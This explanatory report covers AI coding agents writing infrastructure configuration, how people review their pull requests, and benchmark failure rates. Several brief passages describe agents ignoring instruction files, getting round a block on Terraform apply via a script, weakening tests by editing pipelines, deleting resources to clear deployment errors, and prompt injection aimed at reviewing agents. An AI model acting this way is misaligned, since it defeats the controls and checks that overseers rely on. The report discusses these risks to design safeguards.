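# Letting AI coding agents write infrastructure configuration: how reliable the files are and how well people review them

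## What configuration files do and how agents came to write them

A configuration file, in the broad sense, is any file that controls how a team builds, deploys or hosts its software. Infrastructure as code is the practice of describing servers, networks, storage and permissions in such files, which a tool then turns into real resources. For example, a company that needs a server often rents one from a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS). An engineer can rent it through a web page, by typing a command, or by describing it in a file and passing the file to a tool. According to the documentation of Kubernetes, an open-source system for running software across many machines, typed commands leave no audit trail and do not fit into a process in which colleagues review a change before it happens. A file, by contrast, can sit in a shared repository next to the program's code, where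 everyone can see who changed what.

Because configuration files are text, language models can write them. *SWE-InfraBench* (Tarasova, Balp-Straffon and colleagues, 2026) describes early research in which models wrote files for Ansible, a tool that sets up machines, from plain-English descriptions. A coding agent, such as Claude Code, GitHub Copilot or OpenAI Codex, is a language model that reads and edits files, runs commands and repeats these steps until it judges a task done. An agent usually submits its work as a pull request, a proposed change to a shared repository that others can review before anyone merges it. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe, 2026) reports that agent pull requests touching infrastructure code on the hosting site GitHub rose from under 100 a month before May 2025 to 8,057 in May 2026. This count covers Terraform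 and four similar tools but not Dockerfiles or Kubernetes files.

Many developers now review these changes without editing them. The agent writes and corrects the file, and the developer reads it, then accepts it, rejects it or asks for changes. Whether this is a sound way to run servers depends on how often the files are wrong and how often reviewers notice the errors.

### Four kinds of file

A program that works on its author's laptop may fail on another machine that lacks the right libraries. A Dockerfile is a recipe for packing the program and everything it needs into one bundle, an image, from which any suitable machine can start a running copy, a container. These are three of the five lines in a beginner's example from Docker, the company behind the format:

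```
FROM node:22-alpine
COPY . .
RUN yarn install --production
```

The first line specifies an existing image to build on, the second copies the project's files into it, and the third installs the libraries the program needs.

A Kubernetes manifest sets which containers should run and how many copies of each. Two lines do most of the work in the standard example:

```
replicas: 2
image: nginx:1.14.2
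```

Kubernetes starts two copies of the web server nginx and then keeps comparing what is running with what the manifest specifies. If one copy stops, Kubernetes starts another. It does the same when the manifest is wrong, so if an administrator shuts down an unwanted copy by hand, Kubernetes will replace it until someone changes the manifest.

Terraform files describe the rented resources themselves. The extract below comes from HashiCorp's *Apply Terraform configuration*, a tutorial by the company that makes Terraform, and omits a line that selects the operating system:

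```
resource "aws_instance" "main" {
  count         = 3
  instance_type = "t2.micro"
```

Terraform uses this block to rent three small servers from AWS. The approach is declarative, which means the author describes the end result and the tool works out the steps. CloudFormation, AWS's own format, is also declarative. Some teams prefer the AWS Cloud Development Kit, which Tarasova and colleagues class as imperative. Engineers using it write infrastructure in a general programming language such as Python, with loops and conditions, and the kit turns the result into a CloudFormation template.

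The last kind, a pipeline definition, lists the commands that an automation service runs when the code changes. GitHub offers such a service, GitHub Actions, and its introductory example contains these two lines:

```
on: [push]
- run: npm install -g bats
```

Whenever someone pushes a change to the repository, a fresh virtual machine starts and installs a testing tool. Pipelines in actual use then run the tests, build the image from the Dockerfile and apply the Terraform files. They need credentials to the cloud account to do this, so a careless edit to a pipeline can expose access to the rest of the infrastructure.

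### State, plan and apply

The Terraform block above specifies three servers, but it does not identify which machines in Amazon's data centres they are. Terraform keeps that information in its state, a record that links each block in the files to the identity number of a real resource, as HashiCorp's *Purpose of Terraform State* explains. Newcomers are surprised that deleting a block from a file makes Terraform plan to destroy the matching resource. It does this because the resource is still in the state but no longer in the files.

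Terraform makes changes in two steps. In the first, plan, it reads the current condition of the real resources, compares it with the files, and lists what it would create, change or destroy to make the two match, but changes nothing. In the second, apply, it locks the state so that no other run can interfere, makes the listed changes in the order their dependencies require, and records the outcome.

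The plan can show effects that the files do not. In HashiCorp's tutorial *Create a Terraform plan*, the reader changes the value of one key on an existing resource. Terraform cannot update that value in place, so the plan reads "destroy and then create replacement". The resource in the tutorial is a randomly generated name, so losing it does no harm. Changing certain database settings also forces a replacement, and the new database starts out empty. Someone who looked only at the diff, which shows the lines a change adds and removes, would see the new value but not the deletion.

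The main difference between a wrong line in a configuration file and a bug in a program is that restoring the previous version of the file may not undo the harm. A bug does its harm when the faulty code runs, and the usual first remedy is to put the previous version back. Barrak and colleagues point out that an applied configuration change can open a network path, grant a permission or start costly resources. Restoring the old line closes an open port, but it does not get back data that someone copied while the port was open. Restoring the block for a deleted disk creates a new, empty disk.

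As a safeguard, Terraform prints the plan and waits for the user to type "yes" before applying it. The prompt for destroying everything includes the warning "There is no undo", but the ordinary prompt does not, even when the plan contains a deletion. An option described in HashiCorp's *terraform apply command* skips approval, even for deletions, and Terraform treats a saved plan file as already approved.

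### One cycle of review without editing

Suppose a developer wants three servers that the office network can reach, and asks GitHub's Copilot agent for them in a sentence or two. The request leaves most settings open, such as the region, the size of the disks, and who else may connect, so the agent has to fill them in. It edits the Terraform files, runs what checks it can, revises the files, then opens a pull request and asks for a review.

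The automated checks come next, and this is the first point at which a person can notice an error. By default, GitHub does not run pipelines on Copilot's changes until someone clicks a button to allow it. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* advises people to inspect the changes before clicking, especially changes to the pipeline files, because a pipeline may have access to secrets. Since March 2026, administrators have been able to remove this delay and let the checks start at once, using a setting announced in GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026).

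The checks may include tests and a policy scanner, a program that compares configuration files with fixed rules. They should also include a plan, which gives the reviewer a second chance to catch mistakes. The ready-made pipeline in HashiCorp's *Automate Terraform with GitHub Actions* posts a comment on the pull request with the number of resources to add, change and destroy, and a link to the full plan. A reviewer who expected three new servers and reads "1 to destroy" has reason to stop. On HCP Terraform, HashiCorp's hosted service, every contributor can see whether the plan succeeded, but only people with the right permission can open it, according to HashiCorp's *UI and VCS-driven run workflow*.

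The reviewer then reads the diff, which in this example contains a firewall rule with the address range `0.0.0.0/0`. The rule lets in the office along with every other address on the internet. A reviewer will catch this only if they know the notation and think about who should be kept out.

A reviewer can merge the pull request, reject it or comment on it. If the reviewer mentions Copilot in a comment and asks for a change, such as a narrower range, the agent starts a new session on the same pull request with context from the earlier one, and the checks and review are repeated. GitHub also lets reviewers push their own corrections to the branch. If the repository requires approvals, a colleague has to give one because the approval of the developer who requested the work does not count; otherwise, no second person has to review the change.

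After a merge, HCP Terraform makes a fresh plan and, by default, waits for an authorised person to press "Confirm & Apply" before applying it. That person has the last chance to catch an error before it takes effect. The fresh plan is worth reading because, as HashiCorp's *terraform plan command* warns, the plan shown during review can be out of date if other people have changed the same system in the meantime. Many teams will find the extra confirmation tedious, and HCP Terraform's "auto apply" setting removes it. HashiCorp's ready-made GitHub pipeline also goes straight from merge to apply by confirming its own run. Merging is then the last human decision, and any errors noticed later will show up in the running system. The pull request is a poor place to check for a failed apply, because HCP Terraform leaves the green mark from the successful plan in place even if the apply fails.

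### Five levels of error

Some errors in a configuration file are much easier to find than others. The same request for three servers can go wrong at any of five levels.

1. The file does not parse. The agent has left out a closing bracket, and Terraform cannot read the file. It stops with an error that includes the line number and the type of problem, as HashiCorp's *Troubleshoot Terraform* describes.

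2. The plan fails. The brackets match, but the file refers to a setting or a variable that does not exist. Kubernetes has no plan step of this kind, but it runs a comparable check: under the default setting of its command-line tool, it rejects a manifest with unknown or duplicate fields.

3. Deployment fails. The plan looks right and AWS refuses part of it, perhaps because the account has reached its limit on servers. HashiCorp demonstrates the problem by having the reader delete a storage bucket after the plan and before the apply, which then fails because the bucket is gone. Terraform does not roll back a half-finished apply, so the first two servers may exist, and cost money, while the third does not.

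4. The file deploys something other than what the person asked for. Two servers appear, or three in the wrong country. Every command succeeds.

5. The file deploys what the person asked for, insecurely. The three servers run and the office can reach them, along with everyone else.

*SWE-InfraBench* shows that an infrastructure edit can look acceptable and still be wrong. Tarasova and colleagues gave models 100 tasks, each a change to an existing Cloud Development Kit project, and tested whether the resulting templates had the right resources, permissions and connections. Every edit by the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025, fitted into the existing code, but only 34% passed all their tests. Some of the failures may have been broken builds, which a tool would have reported. But the model passed 53% of the individual tests, so many of the failed edits must have been partly correct,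 and a hurried reader is likely to approve infrastructure that is partly correct. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is several generations old by December 2026, so its score doesn't show how often current agents fail.

Insecure files can be even harder to spot, because the flaw may be a missing line. Docker's five-line beginner's file builds a working application, but Docker warns that the image is not as secure as it could be. A fuller example on the same page adds two instructions that create an ordinary user account and switch to it, so that the program does not run as root, the account with unrestricted rights inside the container. The application can look the same to someone trying it out, so a reviewer of the shorter file has to know that the two instructions belong there.

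Engineers call a setting a misconfiguration when the tool accepts it but it is insecure, wasteful or not what anyone intended. Terraform rejects a file with a missing bracket but accepts one that leaves a firewall open. A policy scanner may catch the open firewall if it has a rule for it, but no general rule can specify how many servers the developer wanted. Catching that kind of error depends on the reviewer, whose characteristic failure is over-reliance, which means accepting a system's output more readily than its accuracy warrants. Over-reliance therefore depends on both how often the reviewer accepts files and how often the agent gets them right. If 80 of an agent's 100 files are sound and the reviewer accepts 95, at least 15 flawed files get through. A reviewer who accepts 95 of 100 files from an agent that gets 97 right is not accepting too many, even if both reviewers read equally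 carelessly.

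## Four views on whether human review is enough

Engineers disagree about whether reading an agent's work is enough to make it safe. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) gathered 38,709 blog posts, articles and forum threads about code review and analysed a sample of 3,100 from 2025 and 2026. Some engineers complain that agents produce code faster than anyone can review it, while others think AI can do the reviewing too. Still others worry that developers no longer come to understand their own systems through review.

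That debate covers all code. For infrastructure there are four main positions, which overlap enough that some of the people below hold more than one.

### A person reads every change before it takes effect

The case for delegation starts from the fact that a configuration file does nothing until someone applies it. In *AI Coding Assistants and Infrastructure as Code*, Moustakis (2026), a solutions architect at AWS, gives the rule as "The agent produces diffs, not deployments." In his scheme, the agent writes the file, people approve the pull request, and a pipeline applies the change after the merge. The agent has only short-lived, read-only credentials, so it cannot apply anything itself. If it misunderstands a request and the reviewer notices, the mistake wastes only some of the reviewer's time.

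The argument also relies on the files being easy to read. Because Terraform is declarative, a reader rarely has to trace loops and branches to find out what a file will do. In *Why Terraform Is More Relevant Than Ever in the AI Era*, Osterman (2026), founder of the infrastructure company Cloud Posse, contrasts this with no-code platforms, which customers cannot easily audit or extend. He recommends small pull requests that can each do only limited damage. He also thinks agents have made infrastructure code accessible to newcomers, who no longer have to be Terraform experts but do have to know what they want and be able to review what the agent writes.

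Microsoft (2026) holds a similar view. It says agents can write or check the files, but the files should stay explicit, declarative and readable by people, because audits, rollbacks and incident response depend on them. Microsoft does not expect this arrangement to last forever, and thinks agents may eventually change where the authoritative description of a system is kept.

Terraform's plan is probably the best reason to think that review works better for infrastructure than for code in general. Someone reviewing an ordinary program has to work out what it will do from the text and whatever tests exist. A Terraform reviewer can also read the plan, which lists the effects of a change, including replacements that the diff does not show.

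In *Code review in the age of AI*, GitHub argues that the developer who clicks "Merge" is accountable for the code, whoever or whatever wrote it, and that nothing should ship until a person is willing to own it. Developers told GitHub's Copilot review team in interviews that they examined AI-written diffs as closely as their colleagues' work. Developers who ran a Copilot review on their own code before opening a pull request cut the later back-and-forth by about a third. However, GitHub sells Copilot, and what people say in interviews is weak evidence of how closely they read when they are busy. GitHub also writes that the original merge button stayed inactive until another developer approved, but today that is true only of repositories that require approvals.

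Supporters of this view attach conditions to it. Moustakis warns that renaming a resource in a file can make Terraform destroy the real one and build another, and that the running system may no longer match the files an agent is editing. Agents also refer to module versions that do not exist, leave out required tags, and write new modules where they should reuse old ones. He reports that many engineers have stopped looking at the code their tools produce. His guarantee against disaster is therefore that the agent has no credentials, with review as an additional safeguard. Osterman lists "Code review that humans actually do" among the things a team needs before it brings in agents. Both are defending careful review, without claiming that most teams practise it.

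### Mandatory reading gives only an appearance of assurance

*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, June 2026) makes the fullest case for the opposite view, arguing that human review should no longer be compulsory for most changes. Monperrus, a computer scientist at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, ran no new experiment and bases his three claims on other people's results. The claims are about software in general, so applying them to infrastructure requires some inference.

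**Agents can serve every purpose of review, faster and more cheaply.** Monperrus takes the purposes of review from earlier research at Microsoft and Google: finding defects, enforcing style, passing on knowledge, and keeping a team aware of how its code is changing. He thinks people are poor at finding defects, and cites a 2015 paper by Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, which concluded that code reviews at Microsoft did not find deep bugs. While a human reviewer reads a diff, an agent can read the whole file, the tests, the documentation and the history of every function the change touches, then write and test a fix, at any hour. It can also produce explanations on demand, which Monperrus considers a better way to spread knowledge than a busy colleague's comments.

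Monperrus's evidence that agents are capable enough comes mostly from SWE-bench, a set of real problems reported in Python projects. GPT-4 solved about 1.7% of them in early tests, and by late 2025 the best agents solved more than 70%. These results are impressive but indirect, because agents in that test get a description of the problem, while a reviewer has to notice problems nobody has described. None of the tasks involves a Terraform file, either. Monperrus also cites more direct evidence from studies in which models wrote review comments roughly as good as those of trained reviewers. He offers no separate argument about team awareness, and concedes that teams would lose informal conversations and need pair programming and mentoring to make up for them.

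**Having agents write and people review is a dead end.** Monperrus argues this about review without editing, for two reasons. First, he says it provides no real assurance, because a model can write hundreds of plausible lines containing errors that nobody can see without running the tests or tracing the data through the program. Reviewers approve the code because it looks right, the tests pass, and real scrutiny would take too much effort. Second, he says it doesn't scale. Developers at large organisations already spend 10–15% of their working hours on review. If agents multiply the number of changes, the queue grows and people read faster to clear it, so the team loses much of the speed it gained and is little safer.

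Monperrus's argument is weakest in its evidence for rubber-stamping. It relies on the same 2015 paper, which predates coding agents and so cannot show how people treat the agents' work. Infrastructure reviewers also have the plan, but that does not fully answer Monperrus, because an overly broad firewall rule looks the same in the plan as in the diff.

**The costs of human review now exceed its benefits.** Monperrus argues that as reviewing agents improve, fewer defects remain that only a person would catch, while the person's time costs as much as before. The logic is sound, but he has no count of the defects that only people catch, so it is his judgement that the costs already exceed the benefits. He also describes agent reviews as "deterministic", meaning that the same input always gives the same result. Moustakis takes the opposite view and sees agents' unpredictability as the main problem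 they bring to operations.

Instead of requiring people to read every change, Monperrus wants a separate agent to review each one and produce test coverage, security results and a record of its reasoning. People would step in when the agent reported uncertainty or when a change crossed a set risk threshold. He keeps human approval for high-risk changes, new architectural choices, and regulated code for which a named person is legally accountable. In his conclusion he adds changes whose correctness depends on requirements that no agent has seen. This addition matters a good deal for infrastructure, because a short request leaves many settings open and a second agent can't see requirements that exist only in the developer's head any better than the first can.

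Monperrus also answers five objections.

- *Agents miss things and approve anyway.* He would have several independent agents review each change and require them to agree, and would train them to report when they are unsure.
- *A model may overlook the kinds of mistake it tends to make.* He would give security approval to specialised models.
- *An attacker can hide instructions to the reviewing agent inside the code.* Monperrus accepts that nobody has fully solved this, and that human reviewers do not have the weakness.
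- *Only people can judge whether a change fits the long-term design.* He replies that reviewers of individual pull requests rarely do this, and that design documents and dedicated architecture reviews are the place for it.
- *Someone has to be accountable for ethical consequences.* He assigns that work to the people who set requirements and monitor the system in use, with uncertain cases going to a person.

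The closest view from an infrastructure specialist is milder. In *Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops*, Morris (2026), who works on cloud technology at the consultancy Thoughtworks, agrees that people who inspect every line become a bottleneck. He wants them to work "on the loop", improving the specifications, tests and guidance that surround the agent. If an agent leaves a port open, a person in the loop asks it to close the port, while a person on the loop adds a check so that no later file can leave that port open. Morris still thinks human judgement beats a model's in many situations, but he expects people to withdraw almost entirely from standard, frequent kinds of work as the checks around that work improve.

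Some teams have already gone further. Atomic Object's *Here's What I'm Learning from a New Policy on AI Code Review* describes working with a client whose developers now need only an AI tool's approval to merge, and expresses some sadness about the change. But GitHub, which makes one of the most widely used reviewing agents, warns in its *Application card* for Copilot agents that the reviewer may miss problems, especially in large or complex changes, and asks customers to add careful human review.

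### The right amount of review depends on the change

A third group of engineers wants strict rules for dangerous changes and looser ones for the rest. A new name tag on a server and a new rule about who can log in to it may each take up one line of a diff, but treating them alike either wastes time on the tag or neglects the login rule.

Soualhi and Suleiman (2026) make the most concrete proposal. In *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*, they studied 26,999 pull requests from the summer of 2025 and found that many agent changes touching infrastructure were merged with no outside review. They want each repository to name owners for its pipeline, Terraform and Kubernetes directories. Any pull request that touches those directories would need approval from at least one person other than its author and could not be merged automatically. Changes to application code alone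 would go through as they do now.

Soualhi and Suleiman are most worried about pipelines because, unlike other files, pipelines run the tests. If an agent edits the pipeline and the application in one pull request, passing tests mean little, because the edit may have weakened them. An attacker can also use pipeline edits to run commands on the build machines. GitHub holds Copilot's workflows by default, which reduces the risk of such an attack, though GitHub acknowledges that the wait delays test results.

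Moustakis draws finer distinctions within Terraform. His sample project requires human approval for changes to permissions, firewall rules, network routing, provider versions, the location of Terraform's state, and anything in production. The agent may format and validate files freely, must ask before it runs a plan or imports a resource, and may never run apply or destroy. He does not trust these written rules to be enough on their own. The approval list is in an instruction file, which agents sometimes ignore. An agent could also get around a block on the apply command by running it from a script.

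HashiCorp enforces policies outside the agent's control. On HCP Terraform, they run between the plan and the apply. A mandatory policy stops any run that breaks it, while an advisory one only gives a warning. A company might forbid public databases, for example, but only warn about missing labels. An agent without special permissions cannot switch off a mandatory policy. HashiCorp insists that an agent's checks on its own work do not count as a control, since an agent can reason its way to a wrong change that still passes them. Scalr, a competitor, similarly advises customers to separate the agent that wrote a change, the automation that checked it and the person who approves it, because combining any two weakens the review.

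HashiCorp is hard to place in this dispute. Its workflow has a person approve the merge, which seems to support reading every change, but it also argues that "review by eyeball" suited human authors working at human speed and no longer works with agents. InfoQ's *HCP Terraform Positions Itself as the Control Plane for AI-Driven Infrastructure* (2026) describes the company's guidance as a move from human judgement to automatic enforcement. The same article covers HashiCorp's rival Pulumi, whose agent previews its changes, works within the permissions of the person who started it, and opens pull requests for people to review. All three companies sell the controls they recommend, which is a reason to look for independent evidence that the controls work.

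Monperrus also leaves risky changes to people, so his position is closer to this one than his paper's title suggests. They differ on how to decide which changes are risky. Monperrus would let the reviewing agent flag many of them itself, while Soualhi and Suleiman want a fixed rule that applies whether or not the agent sees a problem.

It is hard, however, to write a fixed rule that identifies dangerous changes. A rule based on directories treats a new name tag in a Terraform file the same as a new administrator, so a team that works mostly on infrastructure is back to reading nearly everything. A rule based on the type of setting is less burdensome, but it can miss an ordinary-looking edit that forces Terraform to replace a database, which a rule that looks for deletions in the plan would catch. A rule requiring approval can guarantee only that someone approved the change, not that they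 read it properly.

### People who stop writing configuration lose the ability to judge it

The fourth position is much older than language models. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) wrote about industrial plants and aircraft in which a computer had taken over the routine work. She observed that designers who automate a job because people are unreliable still leave people with whatever the designers could not automate, which is usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails. She gave several reasons why people would do both badly.

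Physical skill fades without practice. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects. After a long period of only monitoring, the experienced operator may perform like the inexperienced one, but will have to take over when something has already gone wrong and the task is harder than usual.

Knowledge fades too, and this is the part of the argument that best fits configuration files. People recall what they use often, and they learn how a system behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching could replace this practice. She noted a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. By analogy, an engineer who spent ten years writing Terraform by hand may review an agent's work very well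 today, but we can infer little from that about how well a new engineer who has only ever reviewed will do the same job in 2036.

Operators also need a sense of what the plant is currently doing. Manual operators used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get it. Someone who has to step in suddenly lacks it and must make decisions with very little information.

Bainbridge's last reason concerns monitoring itself. Experiments on attention had shown that even highly motivated people cannot watch a source of information for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. Keeping a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She also called the job "an impossible task" because the company installed the computer to make better decisions than the operator, yet expects the operator to say which of its decisions are wrong.

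The loss of knowledge and the difficulty of overruling something that is usually right both apply to code review. The half-hour limit on attention applies only loosely, because a pull request waits and a reviewer can take a break. Reviewers also don't need to react quickly by hand. The blog post *AI and the ironies of automation* connects Bainbridge's work to language models because Bainbridge was writing about automation that still needs a person to check the results and step in, which is how most people use language models now.

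Bainbridge's argument favours human review less clearly than its modern supporters sometimes imply. She concluded that machines, not people, should watch for rare faults, which is close to what Monperrus wants. But she then asked who would notice when the alarm stopped working, and Monperrus has no complete answer to that.

The idea already has supporters in operations. Great Circle (2026) credits the engineer John Allspaw with bringing it to people who run large software systems, and describes a double bind in which an operator is less aware of what is happening now and, over time, less practised at dealing with it. J. Paul Reed, who manages responses to outages at the financial company Chime, argues in *The Ironies of A^2 I^2*, a conference talk published in May 2026, that people review AI-written code both to check that it is correct and to make sure someone understands what it was meant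 to do if it fails two weeks later. By this standard, a review that correctly approves the code is still a poor one if the reviewer learned nothing from it.

Reed's best example comes from another company. During an outage, engineers there asked an AI to copy a missing feature from a Java program into one written in Go. They used the AI because they knew little Go, which also made it hard for them to review the code it wrote. That code caused a second outage. Reed thinks this made the whole episode two or three times as long, though he admits he cannot prove it. The example clearly shows what happens when reviewers lack the skill to check the code. It is weaker evidence that delegation destroys skill, because the team knew little Go to begin with.

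The remedies all take time. Bainbridge suggested that operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on simulators if managers dismissed that idea. She thought the most reliable systems might need the most operator training, since their operators get the least practice. Reed recommends rehearsing outages. When someone in his audience asked how to keep engineers' skills up once AI does all the work, he called it a question about incentives and did not claim to have solved it.

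The sharpest disagreement here is between Osterman and Reed. Osterman thinks people can review infrastructure code without being experts at writing it. If Bainbridge's argument holds for configuration, they can review it only while they remember how to write it, unless they find another way to learn.

### The questions that divide them

Much of this disagreement is about facts and would shrink if people knew more about, for example, how often agents get configuration wrong. A fairly inattentive reviewer is enough if the agent makes a serious mistake in one file out of a thousand, but not if it makes one in five. The kind of error matters too, because a file that exposes a database without triggering an error does far more harm than one that fails to parse.

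The rate also needs to be compared with the rate for files people write, since people leave firewalls open too. If agents' files are about as good as people's, the case for special rules rests mainly on the increase in the number of files. If agents' files are worse in particular ways, such as granting broader permissions, those are the areas where named approvers make sense.

The case for reading every change depends on ordinary engineers, not only specialists, being able to find the flaws that matter in a diff and a plan. Monperrus expects them to miss most of the subtle flaws. If Bainbridge's argument is right, reviewers should also get worse at finding flaws the longer they go without writing configuration themselves.

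Whether human review is enough also depends on how much review actually happens. Agarwal and colleagues tried to measure this from public records of merges and comments, and found that reasonable choices in the analysis could reverse the answer. For example, when the developer who gave an agent its task approves the result, one researcher may count an independent review and another may count an author checking their own work. That choice alone decided whether agents' pull requests appeared to get more or less independent review than people's. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that such data can show what is changing but not why, and built a theory of 26 factors and 67 links between them for others to test. In that theory, whether AI makes review better or worse depends on the expertise of a team's members and on how the team organises its reviews. The theory is based on what engineers have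 written, so it remains a set of hypotheses.

Monperrus and HashiCorp both rely on automated checks. HashiCorp's policies can enforce only the rules that someone has written down, while Monperrus's reviewing agents might also catch mistakes that no rule covers, provided they do not tend to miss the same mistakes as the agent that wrote the file.

All four positions also share the assumption that harmful changes go through a file that a person or a machine could review. An agent with a command line and live credentials can delete a database without changing any Terraform, and neither human nor automated review of pull requests would catch it.

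## How often agent-written configuration fails to work

Since at least 2023, researchers have measured how often language models get configuration files wrong, and they report failure rates from under 10% to over 80%. Much of this range comes from differences in how they define success. Some accept a file if Terraform can plan it, others only if AWS deploys it, and the strictest check the result against an engineer's list of requirements. Results also depend on the number of attempts, because an agent that can run a check, read the error and try again does far better than a model with only one attempt. Most headline scores are for first-attempt success, although people who use coding agents let them retry.

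### Terraform files written in one attempt

In 2024, Kon, Liu and colleagues published *IaC-Eval*, a set of 458 Terraform tasks. Each task pairs a plain-English request with a machine-readable description of what the infrastructure should contain. A file succeeds if Terraform accepts it and a policy program then confirms that it matches the description. The benchmark does not deploy the files. The best model, GPT-4, succeeded on 19.36% of the tasks on its first attempt, although it solved 86.6% of the problems in EvalPlus, a popular Python benchmark. Public examples of infrastructure code are relatively scarce, which probably explains part of the gap.

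That score is now out of date, and the benchmark was faulty. *IaC Generation with LLMs* (Nekrasov, Fossati and colleagues, 2025) found that only 59% of the benchmark's reference answers got as far as a successful Terraform plan. The team also corrected 117 of the 458 policies, which either contained errors or accepted only one way of meeting the request. On the repaired benchmark, using a local imitation of AWS, GPT-4o succeeded on 27.1% of the tasks.

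Nekrasov and colleagues found that, of GPT-4o's 458 files, 288 failed Terraform's own checks, 46 passed those checks but did not match the request, and 124 passed everything. The rejected files contained 774 errors, of which only 12 were mistakes in Terraform's basic grammar. Nearly all the others broke the rules about which settings each type of resource accepts. In 326 cases GPT-4o used an argument (a named setting) that Terraform does not allow, in 140 it left out a required one, and in 44 it named a type of resource that does not exist.

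In one file, for example, GPT-4o gave a DNS record a setting called `set_identifier`, and Terraform stopped with the message that this argument "is not expected here". Outdated knowledge of Terraform seems to explain few of these errors. Nekrasov and colleagues checked the change history of Terraform's AWS plugin and found that only 17 of the 326 disallowed arguments had ever been deprecated. They class the rest as hallucinated, which is a little too strong because their method also counts real arguments in the wrong place. `set_identifier` may be one of these, since DNS records do accept it at the top level. But the change history did not contain any of the 44 unknown resource types, so GPT-4o does seem to have made up plausible names.

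Made-up names waste time but are not very dangerous, because Terraform refuses to plan a file that contains one, so a reviewer never has to spot it. The 46 files that passed Terraform's checks but did not match the request are more worrying. One request asked for a "serverless" cluster on MSK, an AWS service for streaming messages, and GPT-4o wrote an ordinary cluster instead. The request was confused, since it also specified three broker nodes, a setting for ordinary clusters. Real requests are often confused too, and a colleague would probably have asked which kind of cluster the person wanted.

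Jouini (2026), in *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, updated 186 of these tasks for current versions of Terraform and recorded the stage at which each file failed. On the first attempt, GPT-4o completed 41.4% of the tasks and GPT-5.4, a 2026 model, completed 62.4%. The rise in GPT-4o's score from 27.1% to 41.4%, with no change in the model, shows how much scores depend on the choice of tasks and policies.

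Jouini's breakdown also shows that better models fail in different ways. Terraform rejected 91 of GPT-4o's files and only 42 of GPT-5.4's, but the number of files that Terraform accepted and the policy rejected rose from 18 to 28. Jouini calls this "failure promotion", meaning that a file that would once have failed the first check now passes it and fails a later one. If the pattern holds for newer models, reviewers will see fewer broken files, but Terraform will accept a larger share of them.

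### What it takes to deploy a template

A deployment can fail even after its plan succeeds, so Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, tested files on AWS itself. They chose CloudFormation because AWS can delete all of a template's resources in one step, which makes it practical to deploy hundreds of templates.

Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, DPIaC-Eval, has 153 tasks covering 58 AWS services. They started from templates that AWS and others had published. An engineer with three years of AWS experience wrote a plain-English request for each template, and two more engineers checked the requests. Each request gives the purpose and the services needed but deliberately leaves out implementation details. The templates average 155 lines and seven resources, compared with 42 lines and four resources in *IaC-Eval*.

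Zhang and colleagues tested how well six models from 2024 and early 2025 write CloudFormation files. One program checked each file's formatting, a second checked the file against CloudFormation's rules, and then AWS tried to deploy it in an empty account. At the first attempt, deployment succeeded for between 20.8% (OpenAI's o3-mini) and 30.2% (Claude 3.5) of the tasks. The best models succeeded on slightly more than half of the simplest tasks, which have a single resource. On the most complex tasks, the average success rate was 12.8%.

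These rates make the models look somewhat worse than they were. A file fails if either checking program reports a problem, even when AWS would have deployed it. One of the five most common errors was extra spaces inside brackets, which AWS accepts, and o3-mini made three quarters of those errors. The most common error, at 14.7%, was a parameter with no value, such as the name of an access key or an email address for notifications. The request often gave no value, so leaving it blank was reasonable. Of the 465 published templates written by people that passed the check against CloudFormation's rules, only 200 deployed in the test account.

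Zhang and colleagues also built IaCGen, a program that sends errors back to the model and asks for a new version. At each stage, the model gets two tries knowing only what kind of error it made, then four more with the full error message. Within ten rounds, the share of templates that deployed rose to between 54.6% (GPT-4o) and 91.6% (Claude 3.5). Most of the gain came from the full error messages, so giving an agent the text AWS returned helps it much more than telling it "deployment failed".

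The model also needs a record of its earlier attempts. When Zhang and colleagues showed Claude 3.5 only its latest file and error, it kept reintroducing mistakes it had already fixed and needed an average of 5.4 rounds instead of 4.6. With the cheapest model, a deployable template cost about eight cents, including AWS charges.

Scores rose further when a cloud engineer who could see the reference answer gave the models specific corrections, such as the address range to add to a network. With this help, all six models got more than 90% of the templates to deploy within 25 rounds. Zhang and colleagues found that most of these corrections were available in AWS's documentation or on public forums, so an agent that can search the web might not need an engineer to supply them.

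### Deployed but not as requested

A template with two servers deploys without an error even if the customer wanted three, so a feedback loop based on deployment cannot correct the mistake. The loop can also make the template worse, because a model could remove an error by deleting the resource that caused it, and the template would then count as a success.

Zhang and colleagues checked for this on a random sample of 51 tasks. An engineer listed the resources each template needed and the settings those resources should have, and a program looked for them in the templates the models had produced by the end of the feedback loop. On average, 58.8% of the templates had every required resource, 40.5% had every required setting, and only 25.2% had both. The best model on this test, Claude 3.7, reached 31.4%, although about 93% of its templates in the full benchmark had deployed within 15 rounds.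 (Security is a separate problem, and a policy scanner found at least one fault in most of the templates to which its rules applied.)

The 25.2% that Zhang and colleagues call "user requirement coverage" is the share of templates that met every requirement, so a template with nine of its ten settings right counts as a failure. The engineer's list of requirements also reflected the reference template, while the models saw only a request that deliberately left out details. Some templates must have failed because of sensible choices that differed from the reference.

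Jouini estimated how often hidden requirements cause this kind of failure. Even with documentation and retries, GPT-4o produced 14 Terraform files that passed the plan and failed the policy. When Jouini let the model read the policies, it succeeded on 11 of the 14 tasks. The policies for those 11 checked for details the request had never mentioned, such as a particular label on a storage bucket. Two of the other three tasks had policies that contradicted themselves, and the last had a faulty query, so almost none of the 14 failures were the model's fault.

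This makes the model look better, but a developer who sends an agent two sentences still can't count on getting the right infrastructure. A stronger model might infer the unstated requirements more often, or prompt the developer for them. But writing them down is easier and more reliable, and the reviewer will need the same list to check the result.

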